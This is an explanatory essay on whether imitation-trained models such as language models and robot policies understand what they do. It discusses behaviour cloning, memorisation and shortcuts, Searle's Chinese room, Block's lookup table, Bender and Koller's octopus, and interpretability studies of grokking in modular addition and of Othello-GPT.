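# Do imitation-trained models understand the concepts they act on, or only reproduce patterns from training?

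## What imitation training is and what would count as understanding

Imitation training teaches a model to reproduce recorded human outputs, such as the next word of a text, the next movement of a surgeon's instrument, or the label a radiologist gave a scan. Developers call the recorded examples demonstrations. The trained network is a policy, a rule that maps what the system observes to what it does next. Language models get most of their early training this way, and so do many robots and medical image readers.

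Such a policy may copy its experts well through thousands of routine cases and then face one that none of them ever showed it, such as a patient with unusual anatomy. People often ask whether it will cope by asking whether it understands, and some have said yes, even of a surgical robot trained on demonstrations. Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *Why We Care About Understanding*, think there is a good reason to use the word here. On their account, the concept exists mainly to pick out people whose competence will survive unfamiliar conditions, such as a pilot or doctor worth trusting. People see only a small part of another person's record, most of it routine, so they look for signs of what produced that record.

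The dispute is whether copying can produce understanding. Ilya Sutskever, one of the main architects of today's language models, holds that it can. In an example that Queloz and Beckmann recount, he argues that to predict the culprit's name on the last page of a detective story, a model needs some grasp of the facts, lies and motives that came before, and that a stock guess is not enough. Sceptics reply that a system can reproduce the form of expert speech or movement without grasping its content.

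An invented example helps distinguish the terms. There are 90 two-digit numbers, from 10 to 99, so there are 8,100 ordered pairs to add. Someone trains a model on the worked answers to 7,290 of these sums, picked at random, and holds back the other 810. The training set includes 12 + 13 but not 47 + 38.

### One objective for words and movements

In their survey of the field, Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025), in *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, describe a learner that tries to approximate an expert's policy from a dataset of the expert's behaviour. The simplest method is behaviour cloning. Each demonstration supplies pairs of an observation *s* and the action *a* that the expert took, and training adjusts the policy π to maximise

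Σ log π(*a* | *s*),

where the sum runs over every step of every demonstration. The policy gives each possible action a probability, and training pushes up the probability of the one the expert chose. If the sum model gives the answer 25 a probability of 0.5 when it sees 12 + 13, that step contributes about −0.69 to the total. At 0.99 it contributes about −0.01. The highest possible total is zero, which a model reaches by giving every recorded answer a probability of 1.

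Next-word prediction maximises the same quantity. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) show this in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* by treating writing as a sequence of decisions. At each decision, the observation is the text so far and the action is the next token (a word or a piece of one), which is then added to the text. Described this way, next-token prediction is a special case of behaviour cloning. Robotics researchers have also borrowed methods from language modelling. *ACT-JEPA* (2025) describes robot models that cut continuous movements into numbered bins and predict the next "action token" from images and a written instruction. An older project, *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* (2020), trained a single agent to move, look, grab and speak by raising the likelihood of the human's action, whether that was a movement or a word.

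| System | Observation | Expert's action |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | The text so far | The next token |
| Robot policy | Camera images and an instruction | The next movement |
| Medical image model | A scan | The expert's label |
| The sum model | "12 + 13" | "25" |

Rohatgi and colleagues restate an earlier result about this objective. If the network can represent the expert's policy, the gap between the sequences the two produce shrinks as demonstrations accumulate. The gap is a squared Hellinger distance, a standard measure of how far two probability distributions differ, and its bound is inversely proportional to the number of demonstrations. This guarantee is strong, but it covers only cases drawn from the same source as the demonstrations. When the network cannot represent the expert's policy, small errors can also compound. For example, a network driving a car can steer slightly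 wrong, reach a position no expert was ever in, steer a little worse from there, and drift off the road.

In reinforcement learning, by contrast, the learner acts, receives a reward that depends on the outcome, and adjusts, often over thousands or millions of steps. It needs no expert action to match. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis point out that imitation generally aims to replicate the expert, not to find better strategies. Inverse reinforcement learning is a hybrid that uses the demonstrations to infer what reward the expert seems to be pursuing, then trains a policy on that reward. The survey describes it as concerned with why the expert acts, whereas cloning is concerned with how.

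Many current language models are trained by both imitation and reinforcement learning. *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes pretraining and supervised fine-tuning as mostly imitation, with reinforcement learning widely used to align and fine-tune the result. Developers have since used reinforcement learning much more heavily to make reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer. If the sum model had a second training stage, in which it attempted sums from the held-back 810 and earned a point whenever a checker confirmed the total, it may later get 47 + 38 right because of that practice rather than because of imitation. Experiments on today's language models are therefore only partly experiments on imitation, whatever their results.

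### Why a familiar case settles nothing

Two models can both answer 12 + 13 correctly, one by looking it up among 7,290 stored answers and the other by adding. The first relies on memorisation, meaning that its success depends on retaining particular training examples and so does not carry over to new ones. Both models give every recorded answer a probability of 1 and reach the training objective's maximum of zero, so the objective does not distinguish them. Asking for 12 + 13 again does not help either, because the right answer is equally likely whether a model memorises or adds, and seeing it leaves the odds between the two hypotheses unchanged.

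A sum held back from training is a better test. If 47 + 38 was held back, the lookup table has no entry for it. The best blind guess on such sums is 109, the most common total, and it is right only about once in ninety tries. A run of correct answers on held-back sums is therefore strong evidence against the lookup table.

A model can also get 85 for 47 + 38 without adding, by averaging its stored answers to 46 + 38 and 48 + 38. To detect this, a tester has to use a sum far from the stored examples, such as 470 + 380. A three-digit sum is out of distribution for this model, meaning that it differs in kind from the training cases, whereas 47 + 38 was only new. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (Freeborn, 2026) cites a demonstration by Gary Marcus, a psychologist and long-standing critic of deep learning. Marcus trained a small network to return whatever number it received,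 but only on even numbers. The network worked for even numbers near the training examples but produced nonsense for odd ones.

A model can also learn a shortcut, a cue that goes with the right answer in the training data but isn't what makes the answer right. Suppose a model is trained to add two-digit numbers, but sees only the 4,455 sums whose units digits add up to nine or less, so it never has to carry from the units to the tens. Adding each column separately and ignoring any carry gives the right answer to all of these sums, but it gives 75 for 47 + 38. A shortcut can be harder to catch than memorisation because it also works on some new cases, here every unseen sum that doesn't need this carry. If we hold back a tenth of the training sums for testing, a model using the shortcut will answer them all correctly.

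Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis reasonably list generalisation as an advantage of imitation, because a policy that has learned patterns in the expert's behaviour can handle unseen situations that share structure with those it has seen. Whether 47 + 38 shares the relevant structure with 12 + 13 depends on which pattern the model learned, and we can't tell which from its score on familiar sums.

### Three things people mean by understanding

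Disputes about whether a model understands often run together three claims that need different evidence. (Conscious grasp, the felt sense of getting it, is a separate question again, and none of the tests below bears on it.)

The most modest claim is that the system keeps behaving correctly when the case changes. Language research has mostly used this standard. *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding* (2026) recounts that the field has judged systems by whether they can do tasks that people believe require understanding. The evidence is performance on new and altered cases, including some where the alteration changes the right answer. Some philosophers would require nothing more. Robert Brandom, whom Queloz and Beckmann quote, thinks students of mathematics should practise the moves until they master them, rather than wait for an inner light. Queloz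 and Beckmann resist this because competence is hard to observe in full. Any test covers a finite set of cases, and people worry about the cases outside it.

So other researchers look inside the model for structure that matches the subject and drives the output. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, begin with a program that predicts tic-tac-toe boards from a lookup table of move sequences. The program is perfectly accurate, but calling it a model of the game seems unhelpful. They set out criteria for a world model, an internal representation of the state of the thing the data describe. A network's internal activity contains such a model if some simple function can recover the state from it. Researchers usually test this with a probe, a small classifier trained to read a given fact from that activity. To keep the criteria from being trivial,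 the fact must not be just as easy to read from the raw input or from the output. The criteria don't cover the modelling of actions and their effects, which the paper leaves to later work.

In the sum model, a probe that recovers 47 has only recovered part of the input. Finding the carry would be more interesting, but the probe, a simple classifier, could work out the carry itself from the two units digits, so finding it doesn't show that the network computed it. An intervention gives better evidence: an experimenter changes the network's internal activity and checks whether the output changes as predicted. If switching the carry from one to zero while the input still reads 47 + 38 lowers the answer from 85 to 75, the network was using the carry.

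Li and colleagues cite a 2017 experiment in which Alec Radford and colleagues trained a network to predict the next character of Amazon reviews. Radford's team found a single neuron that tracked whether the reviewer was pleased. When they fixed it at zero, the network wrote negative continuations, and when they fixed it at one, it wrote positive ones. The neuron influenced the text but did not determine the next character, so it was at most a partial model of the reviewer. Li and colleagues warn that a network may combine a world model with brittle rules of thumb. They would rather ask about world models than use the word "understands".

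The most demanding claim is that a model's symbols connect to the world. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) retells the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad's comparison of a system that can explain its symbols only with other symbols to a person trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. A model might add flawlessly without linking "47" to forty-seven of anything. Evidence for a link would have to involve perception or action, such as using a camera and a gripper to count out 85 beads when the sum is 85. Robot policies have some link of this sort by construction, but their movements can still be wrong.

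*Asymmetric Communication* (2026) takes the stricter view that meaning comes from shared human practices, and that a more detailed world model brings a system no closer to it. If that is right, no probe or intervention could show that a model means what it writes, however well its internal structure matches the subject. This seems to matter less in the case of the unusual patient, because a system that tracked the anatomy and acted on it would be worth having even if its symbols meant nothing to it.

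### A definition of systematic understanding

Freeborn's paper, from April 2026, offers a definition broad enough to cover machines. It draws on both behaviour and internal structure, and asks for only a modest connection to the world. A system has systematic understanding of some property of a target to the extent that it meets four conditions, given here with the sums as the target and the correct total as the property:

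1. Part of the system works as an adequate model of some aspect of the target. In the sum model, this might be internal activity that represents digits and carries.
2. That model tracks the property without memorising it.
3. Stable links, which Freeborn calls bridge principles, connect the model to the target. Here they include the fixed conventions that turn "47" into an input and read an output as "85".
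4. The system itself can use the model to derive the property, at least approximately. A carry that only a researcher's probe can extract does not count.

This kind of understanding comes in degrees, and memorisation is the limiting case at the bottom. Freeborn makes that precise with description length. A hypothesis *H* compresses the data *D* only if

L(*H*) + L(*D* | *H*) < L(*D*),

that is, if stating the hypothesis, plus whatever it leaves unexplained, takes fewer bits than listing the data. The lookup table fails, because it is the list. At one byte per answer it takes 7,290 bytes, it grows with every sum someone adds, and for three-digit numbers it would need 810,000 entries. The procedure for column addition stays the same length throughout. Compression is not enough, however. The rule that ignores carries is shorter than the correct one, and Freeborn accordingly treats shortcuts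 as compression of the wrong thing.

A tester can apply the definition by changing features that should not matter to the property and checking that the system's answer stays roughly the same. For 47 + 38, the tester could swap the numbers, change the typeface or spell the numbers out in words. The lookup table will often fail the swap, since it lacks 47 + 38 but probably holds 38 + 47. The model that ignores carries can pass all of these tests by answering 75 each time. Freeborn presents stability only as a necessary condition, and because a stable answer can be wrong, as it is here, a tester must also check for correct answers on sums that need a carry.

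The definition has two limits. First, Freeborn does not apply it to large language models, arguing that people tend to confuse two questions about them: whether a model understands language, and whether that gives it any understanding of the world. Second, somebody has to decide which changes should not matter, and Freeborn accepts that this depends on the purpose. The decision is easy for sums, since everyone agrees that the typeface is irrelevant, but it takes clinical judgement to say whether an artery in an unusual place changes the right next movement on a patient.

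## The argument that copying form cannot produce understanding

Freeborn's definition allows a machine to understand something to a degree, and it gives testers something to measure. An older line of argument denies that measuring will help. On this view, a system that learns to copy the form of what people say has no route to what they mean, and a perfect copy would understand no more than a clumsy one. The argument draws on two philosophical papers from 1980 and 1981 and two papers on language models from 2020 and 2021. None of them states all of it, but together they support this version:

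1. A system can give all the right answers without understanding them.
2. Following rules that deal only with the form of symbols is not enough for understanding.
3. Meaning links an expression to something outside language, and text alone does not carry enough information for a learner to recover that link.
4. A language model learns from text alone and runs by following formal rules.

Conclusion: a language model does not understand what it writes, however good its writing becomes.

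The point about formal rules would be enough by itself to establish the conclusion, but it would also rule out understanding in every other computer program, including one that steers a surgical robot. The point about text leads to the same conclusion independently, but only for models that learn from text alone.

### Searle's Chinese room

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, the philosopher John Searle (1980) criticized a Yale program that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man is served a badly burned hamburger and storms out of the restaurant without paying. When asked whether he ate the hamburger, the program could answer that he did not, although the story doesn't include this detail. Enthusiasts took such answers to show that the program literally understood the story.

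Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines himself locked in a room. People outside pass him three batches of Chinese writing, with rules in English for matching the symbols by shape and handing certain symbols back. They call the batches a script, a story and questions, and what he hands back answers, but he doesn't know this. Eventually his answers are indistinguishable from a native speaker's, yet he doesn't understand a word of them. Searle argues that a computer running the same rules has nothing he lacks, so it doesn't understand either, and that its symbols have "only a syntax but no semantics".

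Critics at Berkeley made what is now called the systems reply. They argued that the man is only one part of a system that also includes the rulebook, the scratch paper and the stores of symbols, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answered by having the man memorise the rules and do all the work in his head, without the room. The whole system is then inside him, yet he still understands no Chinese.

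This doesn't quite settle it, because what is true of a man need not be true of everything inside him. An eighty-kilo man, for example, has a heart that weighs about a third of a kilo. Searle's critics can say that the man now contains two subsystems, and that the Chinese one understands Chinese. Searle replies that the English subsystem knows that "hamburgers" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese one knows only that "squiggle squiggle" is followed by "squoggle squoggle". He adds that his critics beg the question, since their only evidence that the Chinese subsystem understands is the quality of its answers, and the dispute is about whether good answers are enough. That seems fair, but Searle also begs the question by assuming that there is nothing more to the Chinese subsystem than shuffling symbols.

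Another group of critics proposed simulating a Chinese speaker's brain, neuron by neuron. Searle replies by imagining a man who turns valves on a huge set of water pipes, with one connection for each synapse, and he finds no understanding there. He thinks a brain causes mental states through its physical powers, which a copy of its formal pattern doesn't inherit. He accepts that machines can think, since he counts brains as machines, and he leaves open whether other materials could also produce thought. But no discovery about a network's internal organisation could change his mind, because he has already granted the program any organisation.

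### Block's lookup table

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block argued that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the information processing behind it. On this view, two systems could behave alike in every possible situation and still differ in intelligence. His example is a machine that stores every possible exchange, searches for whatever the user has typed, and returns the stored reply. It works like the lookup table for sums in the previous section, but it stores conversations.

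The table for the sums needed 7,290 entries, and one for conversations would need far more. Suppose a user types ten-word messages and has only ten sensible choices for each word. The first message can then take 10¹⁰ (ten billion) forms, and the table needs a reply to each. A good reply to the second message depends on the first, so two messages require 10²⁰ replies. Five messages, perhaps a few minutes of chat, require about 10⁵⁰, roughly the number of atoms in the Earth.

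Many people conclude that Block's machine is irrelevant because nobody could build it. They reason that anything that actually holds such conversations must use a more compact method, so its good answers are some evidence about what goes on inside it. Block replies, in a passage reproduced in notes on Podchaser, that his argument "requires only that the machine be logically possible". His opponents were offering a definition of intelligence, and one conceivable exception is enough to refute a definition. *Behaviorism and psychologism* disputes even this reply, arguing that the machine's linguistic behaviour, rather than its inner process, shows its lack of intelligence.

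Block shows that good answers don't guarantee intelligence. This is compatible with the counting argument, which shows that no real system gets its answers from a lookup table like his. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, a survey of the current debate, make the same point about today's language models, which memorise some training text word for word but have a limited capacity to do so, and which produce text that appears nowhere in their training data. However, a model that isn't a lookup table may still rely on a shortcut, such as ignoring the carry in addition.

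### The octopus test

Searle's man and Block's machine never give a wrong answer. In *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), the computational linguists Bender and Koller (2020) imagine a character who eventually gives one.

They begin with definitions. Form is anything observable about language, such as marks on a page or movements of the mouth. Meaning is a relation

M ⊆ E × I,

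that is, a set of pairs (*e*, *i*) in which *e* is an expression and *i* is an intent that a speaker can use it to convey. To understand is to recover *i* from *e*. When someone says "Open the window!", the intent concerns a window, and no window appears in the sentence. A model that learns by predicting text sees a great many *e*'s and no *i*'s.

In the story, two English speakers, A and B, are alone on separate islands and send each other messages by telegraph through an undersea cable. O, a hyper-intelligent octopus who can't visit or see the islands, taps the cable. O knows no English but is very good at detecting statistical patterns. Over time, O learns to predict B's replies with great accuracy and notices which words tend to appear in similar places. But O has never seen a rope or a coconut, and couldn't pick one out from a row of objects.

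O cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place. It manages small talk, which only has to be coherent. Then A invents a coconut catapult, sends detailed building instructions, and asks B how it went and what could be improved. O can't build the catapult and doesn't know what "rope" and "coconut" refer to, but it replies "Cool idea, great job!" because B often answered similar-looking messages that way. A may well accept this reply, but Bender and Koller think that would be because she had supplied all the meaning herself.

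Then an angry bear comes after A. She grabs some sticks and asks B how to turn them into a weapon. O has no idea what she means and can't help. A machine passes the Turing test if a judge can't tell it from a person in written conversation. Bender and Koller write that O would fail the test at this point, except that the bear eats A before she notices the deception.

If the thesis about meaning is right, a learner that has copied only form should manage routine exchanges but fail when a new situation, such as the emergency, requires it to connect words with things. People worry that a learned policy will fail in the same way when it encounters an unusual patient.

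Bender and Koller tried the bear question on GPT-2, a language model from 2019, which replied "You're not going to get away with this!" They also asked it five times to complete "Three plus five equals", and it never produced eight. They argued that no pure language model could solve this problem. That forecast has failed. Millière and Buckner cite solving mathematical problems as an example of what a model can learn from predicting text. But a sensible answer to the bear question from a current chatbot would prove little, because its training text contains plenty of advice about bears, while O had only two people's small talk to learn from.

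Bender and Koller say that O could not have learned what the words meant by listening for longer, however much text it received. People keep coming up with new things to say about a changing world, so a system without meaning would have to memorise infinitely many pairs of message and reply. They conclude that such a system will eventually fail. Defenders of language models use the same counting argument, familiar from the case against Block's machine, to reason that a model that copes with new messages must be doing something better than memorising. Bender and Koller's version assumes that a learner without meaning can only store pairs. But the rules of column addition fit in a few lines and cover infinitely many pairs of sum and answer, and someone could follow them without knowing what numbers are.

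To show more precisely what they think text leaves out, Bender and Koller describe a model that learns from all the well-formed Java code on GitHub without ever seeing a program run. They expect it to fail if asked to execute a program, because code alone doesn't show which inputs lead to which outputs. Colleagues objected that the code on GitHub includes unit tests, which are short checks that state an input and its expected output. Bender and Koller accept that these tests would give the model partial access to what the code does, if the model's developer had equipped it to recognise them. This is a significant concession because ordinary text also contains many recorded results, such as what happened when a cook left out the eggs or how patients fared after an operation.

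They also cite studies of how children learn. Dutch children who choose to watch German television don't learn German from it, and toddlers of 18 to 20 months don't learn a word for an object when the speaker is hidden behind a screen. These studies are good evidence about children but weaker evidence about a learner that reads trillions of words.

### Whether relations among words are enough

Some philosophers and cognitive scientists reject the premise that meaning requires a connection to something outside language. According to Millière and Buckner, Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill argued in 2022 that a concept gets its meaning from its relations to other concepts. "Justice" and "perpetual motion machine" are meaningful, although nobody can point to a clear example of either. People use these relations whenever they write, so text contains plenty of evidence about them, and a model could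 learn them without seeing anything. On this account, O might know a fair amount about coconuts, such as that they grow on trees and can be thrown.

Millière and Buckner list several difficulties for the theory. If meaning depends on the whole web of connections between words and beliefs, changing one belief could change the meaning of every word. It is also hard to explain how relations among symbols determine the conditions under which a sentence is true. And a statistical association between two words may only resemble the inference that connects them. Ned Block, who published his own version of the theory in 1986, also required concepts to mediate between what a creature senses and what it does, and a text-only model does not sense or act in any straightforward way.

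In *The Meaning of Context and Co-text for Human Understanding*, Christoph Durt disputes the computer scientist Christopher Manning's argument that language models learn meanings because they learn many connections between words. Manning gives the example of someone who has never seen or heard a shehnai. Once they are told that it is like a traditional Indian oboe, the word has some meaning for them. Durt replies that this explanation works only for someone who already understands words like "oboe" and "India".

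Durt distinguishes co-text, the text surrounding a word, from context, which also includes the situation, the speaker's purpose, and the world people share. A child learning the word "cat" usually already knows the animal and has been communicating without words, so a single example can be enough. Language models have only co-text. But because people produced that text while dealing with the world, its patterns carry traces of the context, and Durt thinks these patterns can make up for a surprising amount of what is missing. Durt would therefore ask how far co-text can compensate for a lack of understanding, which experiments can begin to answer.

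Other philosophers think a model's words can be about things even if the model doesn't understand those things. Saul Kripke argued that a name refers through a chain of use that leads back to whoever first gave it, so people can refer to someone they know almost nothing about. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen suggest that language models may inherit such chains from the people who wrote their training text. If they are right, O's "coconut" may well refer to coconuts, even though O still couldn't help with the catapult. Millière and Buckner report that Emma Borg accepts that the outputs inherit meaning in this way but denies that the models have what conscious understanding requires.

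### Adding cameras and arms

Searle rejects the robot reply, which he heard at Yale and which holds that the program would understand if a robot's camera and limbs connected its symbols to the world. He imagines himself inside the robot. Some of the Chinese symbols he receives come from the camera, and some that he hands back move the arms, but he does not know this. He follows the same kind of rules as before and understands no more. Durt agrees that sensors and motors would give a language model only more co-text, meaning data related to other data.

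Bender and Koller's argument is narrower than Searle's, covering only systems that do nothing but predict strings. They think a system that also learned from photographs or from interaction with people could conceivably learn meaning, to the extent that the extra data reflected what speakers intended. Their argument therefore doesn't cover a robot policy that learns from camera images and a surgeon's movements, though Searle's does.

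Defenders of the stricter view need to say what a person has that a robot with a camera lacks, because signals from a human eye also reach the brain as patterns of firing. Searle points to the biology of the brain, and Durt to a shared life that has meaning before language, but neither gives a test that a robot could pass.

Millière and Buckner describe a proposal, developed by Millière and Dimitri Coelho Mollo, that cameras and bodies are neither necessary nor sufficient for connecting a model's words to the world. On this proposal, the connection depends on whether training has selected the model's internal states for keeping track of the world. Training to predict text doesn't obviously do that, but later training might, when people rate a chatbot's answers and favour the accurate ones. This later training also weakens the premise that language models learn from text alone, since current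 chatbots go through it and Bender and Koller's definition of a language model excludes systems that do.

### "Stochastic parrots" and two different claims

In 2021 Bender, Timnit Gebru and two colleagues called language models "stochastic parrots", now the best-known slogan of the sceptical view. Durt takes the phrase to mean that a model repeats fragments of text without understanding them. This combines two claims. The first is that, in principle, a system can never learn meaning from form. The second is an empirical claim that actual models only repeat or recombine their examples. Millière and Buckner note that the 2021 paper was mainly about meaning, although people often quote the slogan as a charge of rote copying. Durt accepts the first claim but rejects the charge of rote copying, because language models recombine words in new ways that make sense to readers.

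Either claim could be true without the other. A model might learn a general rule for addition without understanding what a number is, and a robot might have every link to the world that a sceptic could ask for and still copy the nearest example in its training data.

The objective that shaped a system doesn't completely describe what the system does, so it can't establish the empirical claim by itself. People sometimes argue otherwise, saying that the model learned to predict the next word, so that is all it does. Millière and Buckner call this the redescription fallacy. Matthew Kelly, in *Beyond Pattern Matching*, compares it to describing a river as just gravity acting on water, which is true but doesn't explain why the river runs where it does.

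A more careful version of the empirical claim is that models interpolate, doing well on cases close to their training examples and becoming unreliable further away. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell made this case in Science News' *Why large language models aren't headed toward humanlike understanding*. Told that *abcd* becomes *abce* and asked what *ijkl* should become, people and language models both answer *ijkm*. When Mitchell and Martha Lewis set similar puzzles in an alphabet with some letters out of order, people still did well, but the GPT models of the time did worse. Mitchell considers doing the right thing in a new situation the core of understanding, so her scepticism could change with new test results.

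| Claim | What would count against it | Experiments that bear on it |
|---|---|---|
| Running a program is never enough for understanding (Searle) | No test result | None |
| Text alone cannot teach meaning (Bender and Koller) | A text-only model that recovers what its text describes | Studies of the insides of networks trained only on sums or Othello moves |
| Actual models only recombine examples | Correct output on cases unlike the training data | Altered maths and medical questions, unfamiliar routes and orbits, and changed scenes for robots and image readers |

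Evidence from inside networks bears only partly on Bender and Koller's argument. If a network trained only on lists of moves tracks the board, then form carried more information about its subject than their octopus thought experiment suggests. They could reply that a board position is just more structure, with no speaker's intent behind it. They already treat translation similarly, conceding that accurate translation by models trained only on separate texts in each language would seem to contradict them, but adding that it might instead show that translation doesn't require understanding. If they can reclassify every success this way, their claim becomes as hard to test as Searle's.

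Millière and Buckner find philosophers starkly polarised on this question, with no agreement on what would settle it. They trace much of the dispute to unstated assumptions about what meaning and reference are. They think many of the narrower questions about what models can do need experiments that vary the task and look inside the network.

### What follows if the premises are true

If every premise is true, a language model that learns only from text doesn't understand what it writes. But its writing could still be true and helpful, since the man in Searle's Chinese room answers every question correctly without understanding Chinese. To predict failure, a sceptic has to add that a system without understanding can only match new cases to similar old ones. That is the earlier empirical claim, and none of the thought experiments proves it.

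Searle's argument doesn't help a surgeon decide whether to let a robot operate on a patient whose artery is in an unusual place. He would deny understanding both to a robot that handled every such artery perfectly and to one that cut through it. The argument about text doesn't apply either, because the robot learned from images and movements. The surgeon needs to know whether the robot's policy tracks where the artery is or repeats a movement that suited earlier patients.

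## What is inside small models trained on sums and on Othello games

To find out whether a surgical robot's policy tracks an artery, researchers would have to analyze the internals of a large network that processes video. They have had more success with networks small enough to analyze in detail. One learned a kind of addition from examples with answers, and another learned Othello from lists of moves. These networks date from 2022 and 2023 and are tiny compared with current language models, but researchers have examined few networks of any size as thoroughly.

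### Addition on a circle

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, to add numbers from 0 to 112 modulo 113. Totals wrap round to 0 at 113, as hours do on a clock, so 55 + 71 = 126 becomes 13. The network trained on about 3,800 of the 12,769 possible ordered pairs, or 30%. It received each number as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input indicated that 56 comes after 55.

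The network soon answered every training sum correctly, but its accuracy on the other sums stayed low for thousands of passes through the training data. After about 10,000 passes, its accuracy on the unseen sums rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed generalisation "grokking", after Robert Heinlein's invented word for deep understanding. According to *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025), someone first noticed it after going on holiday and forgetting to stop a training run.

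Nanda's team found that the network adds numbers by treating them as angles. On a circle with 113 evenly spaced marks, the number 55 is a turn of 55 marks, or about 175.2°, and 71 is a turn of about 226.2°. Together they make 401.4°, which is one full circle plus 41.4°, the position of mark 13. Because a full circle leads back to the starting point, the method needs no separate step to subtract 113 from the sum of 126.

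The network represents each angle by its sine and cosine, and it combines two angles with the identities that students learn in trigonometry:

cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y*

sin(*x* + *y*) = sin *x* cos *y* + cos *x* sin *y*

It then gives every possible answer *c* a score of cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/113), where *k* is the number of marks that each step covers. The score reaches its maximum of 1 when *c* is the right answer. With steps of one mark, however, the wrong answer 14 would score 0.998, almost as much as 13. The network gets round this by using five circles at once, with steps of 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 marks, and adding up the scores. For 55 + 71 the scores come out as follows if all five circles count equally (in the real network their weights differ somewhat):

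| Marks per step | Score for 13 | Score for 14 | Score for 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| 35 | 1.00 | −0.37 | −0.99 |
| 41 | 1.00 | −0.65 | 0.82 |
| 42 | 1.00 | −0.69 | 0.99 |
| 52 | 1.00 | −0.97 | −0.42 |
| Total | 5.00 | −1.97 | 1.40 |

On the first circle, 21 scores almost as high as the right answer, 13, but its low score on the second circle cancels that out. Only 13 gets a full score on all five circles.

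A pattern in a network's weights may not be the method the network uses, so Nanda and colleagues altered the network and measured the effect on its loss, the penalty that training is meant to reduce. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output raised the loss sharply, while removing everything except those frequencies lowered it by 70%. When they replaced 433 of the 512 neurons in the network's middle layer with simple trigonometric formulas, the loss rose by 3% and accuracy did not change. Blocking the ten directions of internal activity that carry the five sines and cosines raised the loss to 5.27, which is worse than guessing at random among 113 answers (about 4.73). These results are strong evidence that the network uses these sines and cosines to compute its answers.

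Once the researchers knew the method, they could look for it in earlier versions of the network. For the first 1,400 passes, the network only memorised. The trigonometric method took shape between 1,400 and 9,400 passes, but accuracy on unseen sums did not improve during that time. The stored answers faded over the next few thousand passes, and accuracy on unseen sums jumped only then. The training had included weight decay, a constant pressure towards smaller weights, and the trigonometric method needs less weight than thousands of stored answers. Without this or some similar pressure, the network never generalised. With enough training sums, it generalised without the delay.

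Vikrant Varma and colleagues later added detail to this explanation by describing a competition between memorising the answers and using a general method. As in Freeborn's account of compression, the general method wins when it takes less to encode than a list of the answers. A short list takes little to encode, so a network that has generalised should return to memorising if it continues training on far fewer sums. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, reports that Varma's team predicted this reversal and then confirmed it.

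The result shows that training on worked answers can produce a general method, though not necessarily the same one each time. *Clustering and Alignment* (2024) reports that networks trained on these sums may use either of two methods, nicknamed "Clock" and "Pizza". No one tested the network far from its training data. The unseen sums were new pairs of numbers it had seen in training, and it has no symbol for any number above 112.

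### An Othello board that the network never saw

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. A move is legal only if it traps at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs change colour. A list of moves therefore doesn't directly show who holds each square, because a disc that black placed on E5 may be white three moves later.

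Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a transformer called Othello-GPT to continue such lists. Its vocabulary had 60 symbols, one for each square that a player can fill (the four in the centre start full). The researchers gave it no rules and no picture of the board. The main training set contained 20 million games, generated by a computer choosing legal moves at random. On games it had not seen, the network's top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training.

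Othello has far too many possible games for a network to store them all, but the team checked for memorisation anyway. Black has four possible opening moves, so they withheld a quarter of all possible games by training another copy on 20 million games that never opened with C5. When they tested it on games that did, 0.02% of its choices were illegal.

A version trained on about 112,000 games between championship players did worse, with an illegal-move rate of 5.17%. Its training set was less than a hundredth the size of the other, and expert games may also cover a narrower range of positions. The comparison can't separate these two causes, but the second would matter to anyone who trains a policy on expert demonstrations.

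To test whether the network tracked the board, Li and colleagues trained probes to read each square as black, white or empty from its internal activity. A linear probe, which only takes weighted sums of that activity, was wrong on at least 20% of squares. A probe with an extra layer was wrong on 1.7%. This second probe was wrong on about 26% of squares when trained on an untrained network's activity.

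This is weaker evidence than it looks, for two reasons. First, as with the carry in the sum model, the probe might be computing part of the answer itself. Even an untrained network preserves some information about the moves, which is why a probe on it beats the 47% error rate of always answering "empty". But the large drop in error, from 26% on the untrained network to 1.7% on the trained one, suggests that the trained network does most of the computation. Second, a network can contain information that doesn't affect what it does, and even a perfectly accurate probe can't rule that out.

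Li's team therefore changed the network's internal record of the board while leaving the list of moves it received the same. Suppose it is black's turn, black holds C4, white holds D4, and E4 is empty. Black can play E4 because that traps the disc on D4. If the network's predictions depend on its internal record of D4, changing that record to black should remove E4 from the predicted moves, unless black can trap a white disc along another line.

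The team adjusted the network's internal activity, one layer after another, until the probe's output changed to the new colour. They then compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the edited board. Across 1,000 positions, the network wrongly included or left out an average of 0.12 moves, compared with 2.68 if the edits had had no effect. In another 1,000 cases, no legal game could reach the edited board, and the average was 0.06, compared with 2.59 if the edits had had no effect. Memories of training games can't explain this second result, because none of those games contained these boards.

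The failure of the linear probes left some room for doubt. Beckmann and Queloz describe a sceptic who compares the board to a jet stream in a climate model. An expert can find the jet stream in the model's numbers, although no variable stands for it. Nobody would say that the climate model understands jet streams. If only an elaborate probe can recover the board, the Othello model might not understand the board either.

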